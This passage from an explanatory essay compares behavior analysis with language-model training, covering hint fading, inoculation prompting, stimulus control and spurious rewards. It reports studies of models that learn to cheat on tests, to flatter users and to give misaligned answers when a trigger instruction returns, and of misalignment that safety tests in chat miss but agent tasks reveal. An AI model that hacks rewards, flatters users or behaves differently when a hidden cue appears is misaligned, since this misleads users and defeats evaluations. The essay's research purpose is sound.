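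The other evidence is weaker. When Zhang and colleagues gave hints from the start of training instead of waiting, Scaf-GRPO's score fell by 9.2%, which would bring its average down to about 46%, hardly better than plain GRPO. They attribute this to over-reliance on hints. But they tested both trained models only without hints and didn't check whether either did better with them, so the early hints may have done harm in some other way, such as by replacing useful practice.

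*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) reports an average of 62.6 when training gradually withdrew its hints and 60.8 when they stayed the same. The paper presents this as evidence against dependence, but it looks more like evidence of mild dependence, because models that depended on permanent hints would do worse without them than models whose hints had faded. The difference could also come from more practice on the real task, as could the 3.4 points that Beliaev gained by removing the openings at the end.

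Even without that removal, Beliaev's model solved 44.8% of the test problems unaided, against 30.1% after plain GRPO. HiLL also beat plain GRPO even when its hint writer did not account for reliance on hints. A child who depends on prompts may give no answers at all without them, but nobody has shown such severe dependence in a model trained with hints for mathematics. At worst, careless hinting has made the training less useful than it could have been.

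### Paying more for unhinted success

None of these methods uses the most direct treatment for prompt dependence, which is to give a better reinforcer for unprompted answers than for prompted ones. HiLL comes closest, but it lowers the reward only for the model that writes the hints. The model that solves the problems still gets the full reward of 1 when it succeeds with a hint.

The treatment has no effect under GRPO if the program simply gives 0.5 instead of 1 for a correct answer with a hint and keeps hinted and unhinted attempts in separate groups. Halving every reward in the hinted group also halves the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. Beliaev's version of GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so its updates from hinted groups would be half as large.

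If one group mixed hinted and unhinted attempts, a smaller reward for hinted successes would affect the advantages even after division by the standard deviation. Suppose eight attempts have a hint and six succeed, while eight have none and one succeeds. With equal rewards, every success gets an advantage of +1.13. If hinted successes earn 0.5 instead of 1, the one unhinted success gets +2.45 and the six hinted ones get +0.82 each. Liao and colleagues object to mixed groups because the mean no longer describes performance on a single input, which makes the advantages harder to interpret. Training may also become noisier.

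Even then, the treatment would work differently than it does with a child. The child can respond to unequal rewards by not waiting for the prompt, but the model can't decline a hint that is already in its input. Unequal rewards would only change how strongly training reinforces success with a hint and success without one. The treatment would better suit a model that could request hints, as an agent might request help from a tool. A lower reward for assisted success would then discourage requests, much as praise without the toy discourages the child from waiting for the prompt.

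Another approach is to let the model write a solution with the hint and then compute the update as though there had been no hint. This would directly train the model to produce the solution without a hint, which is the developer's goal. Liao and colleagues tried this on their hardest problems, and the average score was 56.5, compared with 59.2 when the update kept the hint in the input. A solution written with a hint can be extremely improbable without it, and they warn that these updates are less stable.

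The comparison between prompt dependence in models and in children is therefore partial and provisional. Assisted and unassisted successes earn equal reward in both cases, and fading the help seems to improve unaided performance a little. But children learn to wait for help because waiting is rewarded, whereas if a model becomes dependent, it is because some of what it learns from inputs with hints fails to carry over to inputs without them. Developers have good reason to follow the general advice to give little help, withdraw it as performance improves and test without it, but no reason to copy the teacher's delays of two and four seconds, which work only on a learner that can wait.

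## Behavior tied to cues that exist only in training

Besides hints, training can contain other cues that the learner won't meet elsewhere. For example, a child taught by one therapist at one table always learns with that voice and that table present. Behavior analysts use the term stimulus control for the degree to which a behavior occurs when a cue is present and not when it is absent. Teachers want some stimulus control, since a child should say "blue" to blue cards and not to red ones. It becomes a problem when the behavior depends on a cue the teacher didn't mean to teach, such as the therapist's voice.

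Behavior usually spreads a little beyond the original cue. *Mediated Generalization and Stimulus Equivalence* defines stimulus generalization as the process by which stimuli physically similar to those present during learning also come to control the behavior. A child who has learned to greet a therapist may greet another adult in the same clinic but not a neighbor in the street, where little resembles the clinic.

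Some learners respond to only part of a cue. Lovaas and coworkers reported this in autistic children in 1971, and behavior analysts now call it stimulus overselectivity. *Naturalistic Developmental Behavioral Interventions* gives the example of a girl who recognizes her father only by his glasses. Overselectivity also occurs in people without autism and depends partly on a child's stage of development. According to *Atypical resource allocation may contribute to many aspects of autism*, the neglected part of a cue can start to control the learner's responses once researchers extinguish responding to the dominant part, so some of these learners must have learned about both.

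If one part of a compound cue already controls a behavior, a part added later may gain little control over it. This effect is called blocking.

In 1977 Stokes and Baer argued that teachers should plan for generalization instead of assuming it will happen. *Generalization and Maintenance of Prosocial Skills* lists the nine strategies they found in earlier research. The first, "train and hope", is the habit they wanted to replace.

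| Strategy | Example: teaching a child to greet people |
|---|---|
| Train and hope | Teach with one therapist and do nothing more |
| Sequential modification | Teach again in each place where greeting fails to appear |
| Natural maintaining contingencies | Teach greetings that other people will return |
| Sufficient exemplars | Add more people until the child greets new ones |
| Train loosely | Vary the room, the wording and the time of day |
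| Indiscriminable contingencies | Make it hard to tell which greetings will earn a reinforcer |
| Common stimuli | Bring classmates into the lessons |
| Mediated generalization | Teach a rule the child can repeat anywhere |
| Train to generalize | Reinforce greeting someone new |

### Cues in a model's input

Any feature of a model's input can act as a cue. What the model learns from one input usually carries over to others because the same weights process them all, but neither training formula has a term that requires this.

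In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that leading models of the time, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1, responded to accidental cues of this kind. For example, a model might reject a true fact because of the question's format. The researchers traced such failures to separate batches of training data in which a format happened to go with a behavior.

Reward training can have the same effect. In *PromptRL* (2026), a reward-trained image generator's score fell from 0.92 to 0.81 when another model paraphrased the requests. Before reward training, paraphrasing had not lowered the score. But a fixed wording doesn't always become a cue. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), models trained with a single template learned to produce random numbers from a stated distribution, and rewording the request barely affected the larger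 models.

### Inoculation prompting

In October 2025, two teams described how developers can use this problem to their advantage. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Suppose the developer wants the model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish.

1. The developer puts the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every question and leaves the answers unchanged.
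2. The model goes through ordinary demonstration training on these examples.
3. The developer removes the instruction before using the model.

When the training instruction was to use Spanish, GPT-4.1 later answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. When it was trained without either instruction, it learned both habits.

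The loss formula suggests why. Training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to one minus that token's probability. If the first Spanish token has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the instruction cuts the push by about nine tenths. Training then has little left to correct in the choice of language, but the capitals are as unexpected as before.

Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by first teaching a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob". That sentence then worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect.

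They also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow misbehavior, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful or malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced these answers with three datasets. The models still learned the narrow misbehavior.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tried four settings: programs that cheat on tests, flattery of users, toxic replies, and restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned ambiance gave a high rating. In the programming setting, they asked for code that passes the one visible test and fails on other inputs. With two of their four instructions, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before, even though every example was a cheat. Instructions that drew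 out more of the unwanted behavior before training generally worked better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Small changes in wording could still matter a great deal. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery far more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

Both teams tested only demonstration training, but in November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat in the company's production environments for reward training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation reduced the resulting emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. The inoculation instruction was present when the model wrote its attempts and when the program computed the updates, but not in the tests. When the Anthropic team instead added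 an instruction to finished attempts and used them as demonstrations, misalignment remained, especially on tasks where the model acted as an agent.

Reward training has no example answer to match, so the explanation from the loss formula doesn't apply directly. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character, and that permission to cheat breaks the association. GRPO may also contribute, because if the instruction leads the model to cheat successfully in all 16 attempts, the cheating gets no further reinforcement. The instruction can also make things worse by leading the model to try cheats it otherwise wouldn't have.

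Alex Mallen, one of Wichers's coauthors, points out that general instructions worked in Anthropic's reward training, while demonstration training needed quite specific ones. One likely reason is that in reward training the model writes its own cheats after reading the instruction, so they are ones the instruction tends to produce. But a demonstration may contain a cheat that a general instruction hardly makes more likely.

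### Prompt dependence on purpose

In inoculation prompting, the developer tries to produce prompt dependence in an unwanted behavior. An instruction helps the behavior occur in training, and the developer then removes the instruction all at once instead of fading it.

Hints for mathematics problems produced much less dependence, perhaps because the model still had to do part of the work. An inoculation instruction can account for nearly all of the unwanted trait, and the model never practices that trait without the instruction.

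The method therefore needs an instruction that can produce the trait. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Adapters* that the method failed for a cipher the model couldn't yet write and for hate speech the model refused to produce. They instead trained a removable set of extra weights to show the trait, attached it during the main training and then discarded it. This suppressed both traits.

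Suppressing a response also doesn't teach a better one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models on users' false answers to arithmetic problems. Placing the instruction after the user's message reduced agreement with the false answers by 20.9 percentage points on average, but the models genuinely corrected the user less than 0.6% of the time. They mostly refused, avoided a clear answer or kept the user's mistake while appearing to disagree.

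### When the trait comes back

If the unwanted trait has come under the control of the instruction, restoring the instruction should bring it back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on five kinds of harmful data with the "malicious, evil" instruction. On average, 1.2% of the models' answers were misaligned when tested with no instruction, and 48.1% were misaligned when tested with that one. Because this instruction is an explicit request for malice, harmless instructions make a better test.

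Dubiński and colleagues found that the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also led models inoculated while learning insecure code to give misaligned answers. The prompt did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction, most of the trained models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When the training instruction was restored, the inoculated models did so almost every time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many cases, although it means the opposite.

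An invented word doesn't solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a new token as the cue, and misalignment often returned even when the instruction negated it.

Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal state just before it answered with its state during inoculated training. The more similar the two states were, the more misaligned answers an instruction produced, with a rank correlation of 0.89. For similarity in the wording or meaning of the text, the correlation was 0.67. In a second experiment, on capital letters, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. This resembles stimulus generalization, except that a person reading two instructions can't easily tell how similarly the model represents them. The evidence is only correlational, and the team chose the layer where the correlation was highest.

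Leakage varies with the training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When the training examples came from another model, 21.6% of its answers to other questions under the original instruction were misaligned, compared with 11.6% when the examples were its own. With a different model, including the written reasoning in the examples lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. These differences may help explain Anthropic's better results, since its models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, inoculation lowered misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and some of the protection remained even with the instruction present, so the method can do more than make a trait depend on a cue.

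### How contrast strengthens a cue

To bring a behavior under the control of one cue, a trainer reinforces it when the cue is present and not when it is absent. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this kind of contrast can also tie a language model's behavior to a cue. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when the input mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

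With only Michael's lists, the trait could go with the name or with the task of writing numbers. The other lists rule out the task. Clarke and colleagues compare this to the Rescorla–Wagner model of Pavlovian conditioning, in which a strong association with one cue limits what a second cue can gain. Presenting the first cue without the outcome weakens it and leaves room for the second. They also give a simple statistical model for the share $L$ of the trait that appears when the name does:

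$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of examples with the cue, $n_c$ is the number without it, and $q$ is how closely the two kinds match, from 0 to 1. The constant $a$ measures resistance to linking the trait with the task, and $c$ measures resistance to linking it with the name. With illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and 5,000 examples with the cue, $L$ is about 0.03 if there are no examples without the cue and 0.76 if there are 100,000 closely matched ones. If the added examples are unrelated ($q = 0$), $L$ stays at 0.03. In the experiment, general instruction data likewise produced no German. The formula doesn't explain why a different model learned the trait from a very large number of examples with the cue alone.

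Inoculation can create the same contrast. When all the training examples were cheats paired with an inoculation instruction, 6.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers under that instruction were misaligned. The rate rose to 15.7% when only a fifth of the examples were such cheats and the rest were normal answers under "You are a helpful assistant". Under that ordinary instruction, the rate stayed near the untrained model's level. A developer who inoculates only the bad examples may therefore make the inoculation instruction a stronger trigger for misaligned answers.

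### Wanted behavior under a fixed instruction

Behavior the developer wants to keep can also come to depend on a fixed instruction. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated inoculation experiments in seven settings and often found that the wanted trait weakened along with the unwanted one. In most settings, even irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus, suppressed some traits when included in training but not in the test. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, however, irrelevant sentences made both traits generalize better.

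An instruction can also suppress the wanted behavior by already making the model produce everything in the training answers. The loss can then barely decrease, so the model learns little of anything.

If a developer trains a model to be careful and honest under one standard system instruction (the text placed before a conversation), some of that behavior may depend on the instruction. Tests that always include the instruction can't reveal this. Anthropic's study showed a similar problem in which the cue was the chat format as a whole. Safety training on chat-like inputs eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. This was a case of training in one setting and hoping the behavior would carry over to others. The developer needs to test with the instruction absent, reworded and replaced, and on other kinds of task.

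### Varying the setting

Teachers vary the people, rooms and materials so that no accidental cue is always present when the learner earns a reinforcer. *Naturalistic Developmental Behavioral Interventions* says varied stimuli are apparently the key to reducing overselectivity. Foodforthought's advice to vary everything that shouldn't affect the response follows the same reasoning.

For models, the simplest version is to reword the instruction. In one of Riché and Warncke's experiments, the wanted trait was answering in French and the unwanted one was writing in capitals. A single inoculation instruction almost eliminated both, while using many rewordings restored the French and kept the capitals suppressed. In most other settings, rewording brought back the unwanted trait too, as one would expect if inoculation works partly by tying every trait to one exact wording. Most of these results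 come from single training runs, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

*PrAg-PO* (2026) varied the templates around mathematics problems during reward training, and the model then scored about equally well with each template. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes training with several templates as a common remedy for sensitivity to wording. It also tried two training objectives meant to improve on that remedy, but they improved only the measure they targeted.

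Varying the wording of training prompts may still leave a broader cue in place. Dubiński and colleagues tested a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure-code requests that gave many educational reasons. The model seemed harmless on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. Riché and Warncke note that even the tokens marking the start and end of a system instruction can become a cue, however much the text between them varies. Similarly, a child who has practiced greetings with ten therapists in one clinic may still greet people only there.

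Stimulus control therefore has a real counterpart in language models. When training pairs a behavior with an accidental cue, the behavior can come to depend on that cue, and varying the cue often helps the behavior appear in other contexts. Overselectivity is a more doubtful match, because nobody has shown that a neglected part of a model's input begins to control its behavior when training extinguishes responding to the dominant part. Developers have good reason to use Stokes and Baer's "sufficient exemplars" for behavior they want to keep, which means adding new instructions and kinds of task until the behavior appears in ones that training never included.

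## Superstition: habits reinforced by accident

A behavior can become a habit because a reinforcer happened to follow it, just as a cue can gain control over a behavior it happened to occur with. Behavior analysts call such a habit superstitious. The idea comes from Skinner's experiment with eight hungry pigeons, described in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948).

A clock swung a food hopper into the cage for five seconds every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed movements so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. A third tossed its head as if lifting a bar, two swung their heads like pendulums, and one made brushing movements toward the floor.

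Skinner reasoned that a pigeon is always doing something when the food arrives. The food strengthens that movement, so the bird repeats it and is more likely to be making it when food next arrives. The interval between feedings has to be short at first, because repetitions without food weaken the movement. Fifteen seconds worked well and a minute much less well, but once a bird had formed its habit, Skinner could lengthen the interval to as much as two minutes.

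One bird's sharp turn of the head grew over many hours into a hop from one foot to the other. After Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly quit, and it started hopping again when he resumed the timed feeding. He extinguished the hop a second time and resumed the feeding again, but this time the bird began walking around the cage and never hopped again. This is good evidence for Skinner's account, because a fresh start should sometimes produce a different habit if accidents determine which one forms, though it comes from a single pigeon.

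Skinner conceded that the food was somewhat related to what the birds did. Pigeons tend to do similar things at a given time after eating, so delivering food every 15 seconds in effect reinforces whatever they usually do 15 seconds after eating.

### What the pigeons were doing

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure in *The "Superstition" Experiment* and recorded what each bird did in every second between feedings. Food came every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging eight seconds. Soon after eating, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or pecked the floor, and these activities varied from bird to bird. As the next feeding approached, all but one bird pecked at the wall around the food opening until the food came. The other bird put its head into the opening, but switched to pecking when the intervals became regular.

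Food rarely followed the turning and flapping, so coincidence can't explain them. Separate accidents are also unlikely to have led nearly every bird to peck the same wall. The sequence changed little when the birds had to peck a key to get the food. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that some of the rituals Skinner saw were activities that fill the time after a meal, and others were food-related movements made in anticipation of the next one. They also pointed to a 1969 experiment by Williams and Williams in which pigeons kept pecking a lighted key even though each peck turned off the light and canceled the food.

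In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) fed four pigeons on Skinner's schedule in a larger chamber. Within two sessions, the birds behaved almost identically. After eating, they circled away from the hopper, then moved back and forth along the hopper wall, bobbing their heads and bumping the wall with their breasts. None pecked the wall, which counts against Staddon and Simmelhag's account of the pecking. Most of Skinner's rituals appeared as parts of this shared routine. When the researchers put the hopper in the middle of the floor, the birds circled it as if foraging on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent feeding brings out parts of a pigeon's natural foraging behavior.

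Skinner's explanation also implies that a bird rewarded equally for many versions of a response should drift into one of them. Hiller (1987), in *Stereotypy of a Spatial Operant in Pigeons and the Law of Effect*, tested this with 72 places to peck. The pigeons kept scattering their pecks, even when only a random 20% of pecks earned food. Hiller could shape them to peck at particular places, so they could tell the places apart. They usually moved only a short way after a peck that earned food, but much farther after one that didn't. Food therefore affected where they pecked next, but this effect did not build up into a habit.

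People don't reliably become superstitious under these conditions either. In *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, Ono (1987) gave 20 students points at intervals of 30 or 60 seconds in a booth with three levers. Only three developed lasting superstitions. One made a few short pulls on a lever and then long ones, and another touched many things in the booth.

Skinner stood by the original observation. In *Upon Further Reflection*, he called it a "surefire lecture demonstration" that produces rituals of "unpredictable topography". Coincidence may explain some of the later results, since Ono's lever-puller had no obvious instinct to pull levers that way. But it is a poor explanation of what most pigeons do. The form of their behavior depends much more on how pigeons seek food, and on how long ago they last ate, than on what they happened to be doing when food arrived.

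### Credit for irrelevant tokens

Reward training seems even more likely than Skinner's clock to reinforce behavior by accident. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens on average for an AIME problem and is rewarded only for the final answer. In Skinner's account, the movement closest in time to the food is reinforced most, but under GRPO a verbal tic in a correct solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

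This doesn't mean that tics accumulate, because wrong attempts contain them too. Suppose the model begins a solution with "Certainly" with probability $q$, and the word has no bearing on whether the answer is right. Let $f_i$ be 1 if attempt $i$ begins with the word and 0 if it doesn't, and let a single number $z$ determine the probability through $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gradient of the log-probability of the choice is then $f_i - q$. Leaving aside clipping and the other refinements, GRPO with step size $\eta$ changes $z$ by

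$$\Delta z = \frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,(f_i - q)$$

The advantages depend only on the rewards, which are unrelated to the word. The average of the product is therefore the product of the averages:

$$E[A_i\,(f_i - q)] = E[A_i]\;E[f_i - q] = 0$$

The second factor is zero because $f_i$ equals 1 with probability $q$. On average, training leaves the word alone.

A single group can still favor one opening by chance. Suppose $q$ is 50%, eight of the 16 attempts are correct, and "Certainly" opens six of the correct ones and two of the wrong ones. The advantages are +1 for correct attempts and −1 for wrong ones, so with $\eta = 1$ the change in $z$ is $(6-2)/16 = 0.25$, and the probability of "Certainly" rises from 50% to about 56%. An imbalance at least this large favors the word in about 4% of such groups and disfavors it in about another 4%.

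These accidents make $z$ wander. In any mixed group the squared advantages add up to $G$, so if an update averages over $B$ mixed groups, the standard deviation of the accidental change is

$$\text{sd}(\Delta z) = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{B\,G}}$$

The wandering grows with the square root of the number of independent updates. The table uses $\eta = 1$, a starting probability of 50% and groups of 16. The last column shows the range one standard deviation either way, which is approximate because the steps shrink as $q$ moves away from 50%.

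| Groups per update | Typical accidental change in $z$ | Probability of "Certainly" after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 22% to 78% |
| 4 | 0.063 | 35% to 65% |
| 16 | 0.031 | 42% to 58% |
| 64 | 0.016 | 46% to 54% |

Larger batches reduce accidental changes in the model's behavior, but they need more attempts. If a developer divides a fixed number of attempts into fewer, larger batches, the accidental changes and the useful learning both shrink in proportion. Raising the step size to recover the learning brings the accidental changes back. A developer can protect against accidental habits by using many attempts for each unit of learning, through either larger batches or smaller steps.

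The process also lacks the feedback that Skinner's explanation depends on. If luck makes "Certainly" more common, it does so in both right and wrong attempts, so the next update is no more likely to raise the word's frequency than to lower it. But if luck leaves nearly every attempt beginning with the word, few attempts without it remain for comparison, and the random steps become very small. The habit may then last a long time, although nothing is reinforcing it.

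### Skinner's clock in a training program

In the experiment that made "superstition" famous, Skinner's birds got the same food whatever they did. The equivalent for a model is a checker that gives every attempt a reward of 1. This has no effect under GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts.

It would have an effect under a policy gradient without a baseline. Every response would then become more probable simply because the model wrote it. If 10 of the 16 attempts happened to begin with "Certainly", $z$ would rise by $(10-8)/16$, or 0.125. This is much closer to Skinner's idea that food strengthens whatever the bird was doing. Subtracting the group's mean eliminates this effect.

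However, food followed only some of a pigeon's movements, so a closer equivalent is to reward some of a model's responses and not others, regardless of their content.

### Rewards by coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialized for mathematics. They trained copies with GRPO and changed only what earned a reward. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before this training.

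| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding wrong answers worked because many of them were close to the right ones, so the reward favored reasoning that was largely sound. It is harder to explain why rewarding responses by coin toss worked. Most of the rewarded solutions may have been correct, but then most of the penalized ones would have been correct too. Rewarding responses with a probability of 70%, 30% or even 0.1% also worked, at different speeds. Giving every response a reward of 0 changed nothing, as the formula predicts.

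The gains hardly appeared outside the Qwen family. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were right much more often than the rest. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually rose to 95.6%.

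They then encouraged the habit of writing code directly, by making the models begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% but lowered Llama3.2-3B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 8.2%. More code could therefore account for much of Qwen's improvement. But rewards assigned by coin toss don't favor code, so something else must have made it more common.

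### Clipping

Shao and colleagues proposed that the cause was GRPO's clipping, a refinement left out of the formula for "Certainly". With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token cancel on average while its probability is within the clipping limits. Above the upper limit, clipping blocks further upward pushes but not downward ones, so on average the token's probability is pushed back down. Below the lower limit, the reverse happens.

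With the usual clipping limit of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 can cross either its lower limit of 0.4 or its upper limit of 0.6. A token that starts at 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. It can't cross the upper one, because no probability can exceed 1, so it never gets the downward correction, though it can still get the upward one. Clipping therefore favors tokens the model was already likely to write.

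Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested this in a setting without language or reasoning, where a program chose between two options with equal average rewards. Training with the plain policy gradient favored neither option, but GRPO drifted toward whichever was more likely at the start. When Qwen was trained on mathematics problems with random rewards, two methods that follow the true gradient left its performance flat, while GRPO raised it in one run and lowered it in another.

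When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer brought a robust improvement, though individual runs could still rise or fall by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got the opposite result on the same model, with accuracy often improving without clipping and sometimes declining with it. They also found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that it contributed at least 17 times less to the update than the unclipped part did. This calculation alone doesn't rule clipping out, and is a weaker objection than their runs without clipping, because a small bias that always points the same way can still matter when the larger part averages out to zero.

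Chen and colleagues think the model's strength matters more. With random rewards, a Llama model trained on a stronger model's solutions improved, while the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much as its larger relative. They calculate how much of the advantage due to correct attempts random scoring removes. If $n$ of $G$ attempts are correct, the average loss is $n(G-n)/G$, which is 4 when 8 of 16 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This loss equals the full advantage that correct attempts would have earned from an accurate checker, so on average nothing useful is left. The calculation can explain why noise disturbs a strong model less, but it doesn't show where an improvement would come from.

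### Had the models seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had memorized the test problems from its training text. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On problems published after Qwen's release, Qwen's rate fell to zero.

Researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined Qwen's performance. One interpretation is that random rewards had helped Qwen recall answers it had already memorized.

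Part of the apparent gain may also come from an artificially low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse when questions are in the official chat format. Much of the apparent learning only returned the model to the score it already had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar doubt about *Spurious Rewards* and other papers, based on comparing the papers' starting scores with official or standardized evaluations.

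However, memorized answers can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also used newly generated problems and did find gains from random rewards. It compared two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on a more selective mixture of text. In each of 16 pairs of runs, both versions trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. With responses written by the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 percentage points on average and the later one gained 13.7, from a starting score of 13.5%. The difference must therefore come from the models themselves.

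In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve the problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

The highest scores warrant some caution because they come from the luckiest of 16 or 32 runs. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, but choosing the best run by its test score introduces some. The average gains are more informative, but even they could occur without the reward teaching the model anything. A model that starts at 13.5% has far more room to rise than to fall, so random changes to its weights could raise the average score.

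*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the cause as unsettled, partly because the experiments used different inputs, models and clipping settings. Shao and colleagues put more weight on clipping in the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, which adds that large gains from random rewards need not reflect "genuine capability improvements". A test of a new reward should therefore compare it with random rewards, on several families of models and on problems newer than the models.

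### What random reward brings out

Shao and colleagues' result is closer to what Staddon and Simmelhag saw in their pigeons than to Skinner's explanation. Food that didn't depend on behavior brought out pecking, which pigeons already do around food. Random rewards led Qwen, which already wrote code in most of its answers, to write more of it. The food and the rewards didn't select these behaviors, so what emerged depended on the learner's existing tendencies.

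Those tendencies aren't necessarily useful. Before reward training, OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers, but 21% of the answers with code were correct, compared with 40% of those without. An update rule that favors whatever is already common would preserve such a habit as readily as a helpful one.

The similar behaviors have different causes, though. Pigeons peck because regular food lets them anticipate the next meal, whereas a perfectly regular reward has no effect on a model trained with GRPO. The model's existing habits grow through clipping, chance, or some other property of training that researchers haven't yet identified.

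The resemblance to Skinner's superstition is therefore only superficial. Rewards coincide with irrelevant features of a model's responses all the time, but under GRPO one coincidence doesn't make the next more likely. The hopping eventually died out when Skinner stopped the food, but the same remedy doesn't work on a model, which keeps its habit when all its attempts stop earning reward.

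## Telling an accidental habit from one the reward paid for

A trained model's useless habit is a superstition only if rewards strengthened it by coincidence. The reward may instead have favored the habit, although nobody intended it to, or the model may have had the habit before reward training began. A developer needs to know the source because each one calls for a different fix.

### The goblins

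In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked the model's verbal tics and found that it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often in its metaphors. According to the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look alarming at the time, but staff and users noticed a bigger one with GPT-5.4.

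ChatGPT users could choose a personality. One, "Nerdy", came with a system instruction to be playful and not to take weighty subjects too seriously. Nerdy responses were 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

These figures don't show that a reward was responsible, because an instruction to be playful might lead any model to mention goblins. The company therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reward training that mentioned the creatures with responses to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to favor the responses that mentioned them in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

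This is what distinguishes the goblins from an irrelevant opening such as "Certainly", which on average gets no push from training. If a word appears in a share $q$ of attempts, and their advantage is higher than that of the other attempts by $d$ on average, the average push under GRPO is

$$q(1-q)\,d$$

Suppose half the attempts contain the word and $d$ is 0.1, a tenth of the standard deviation of rewards within a group. With a step size of 1 and 16 groups of 16 attempts per update, the word's probability rises to about 87% after 100 updates. With no difference in reward, chance would typically leave it between 42% and 58%. The effect of a reward difference grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the effect of chance grows only with the square root of that number, so even a slight difference in reward soon outweighs chance.

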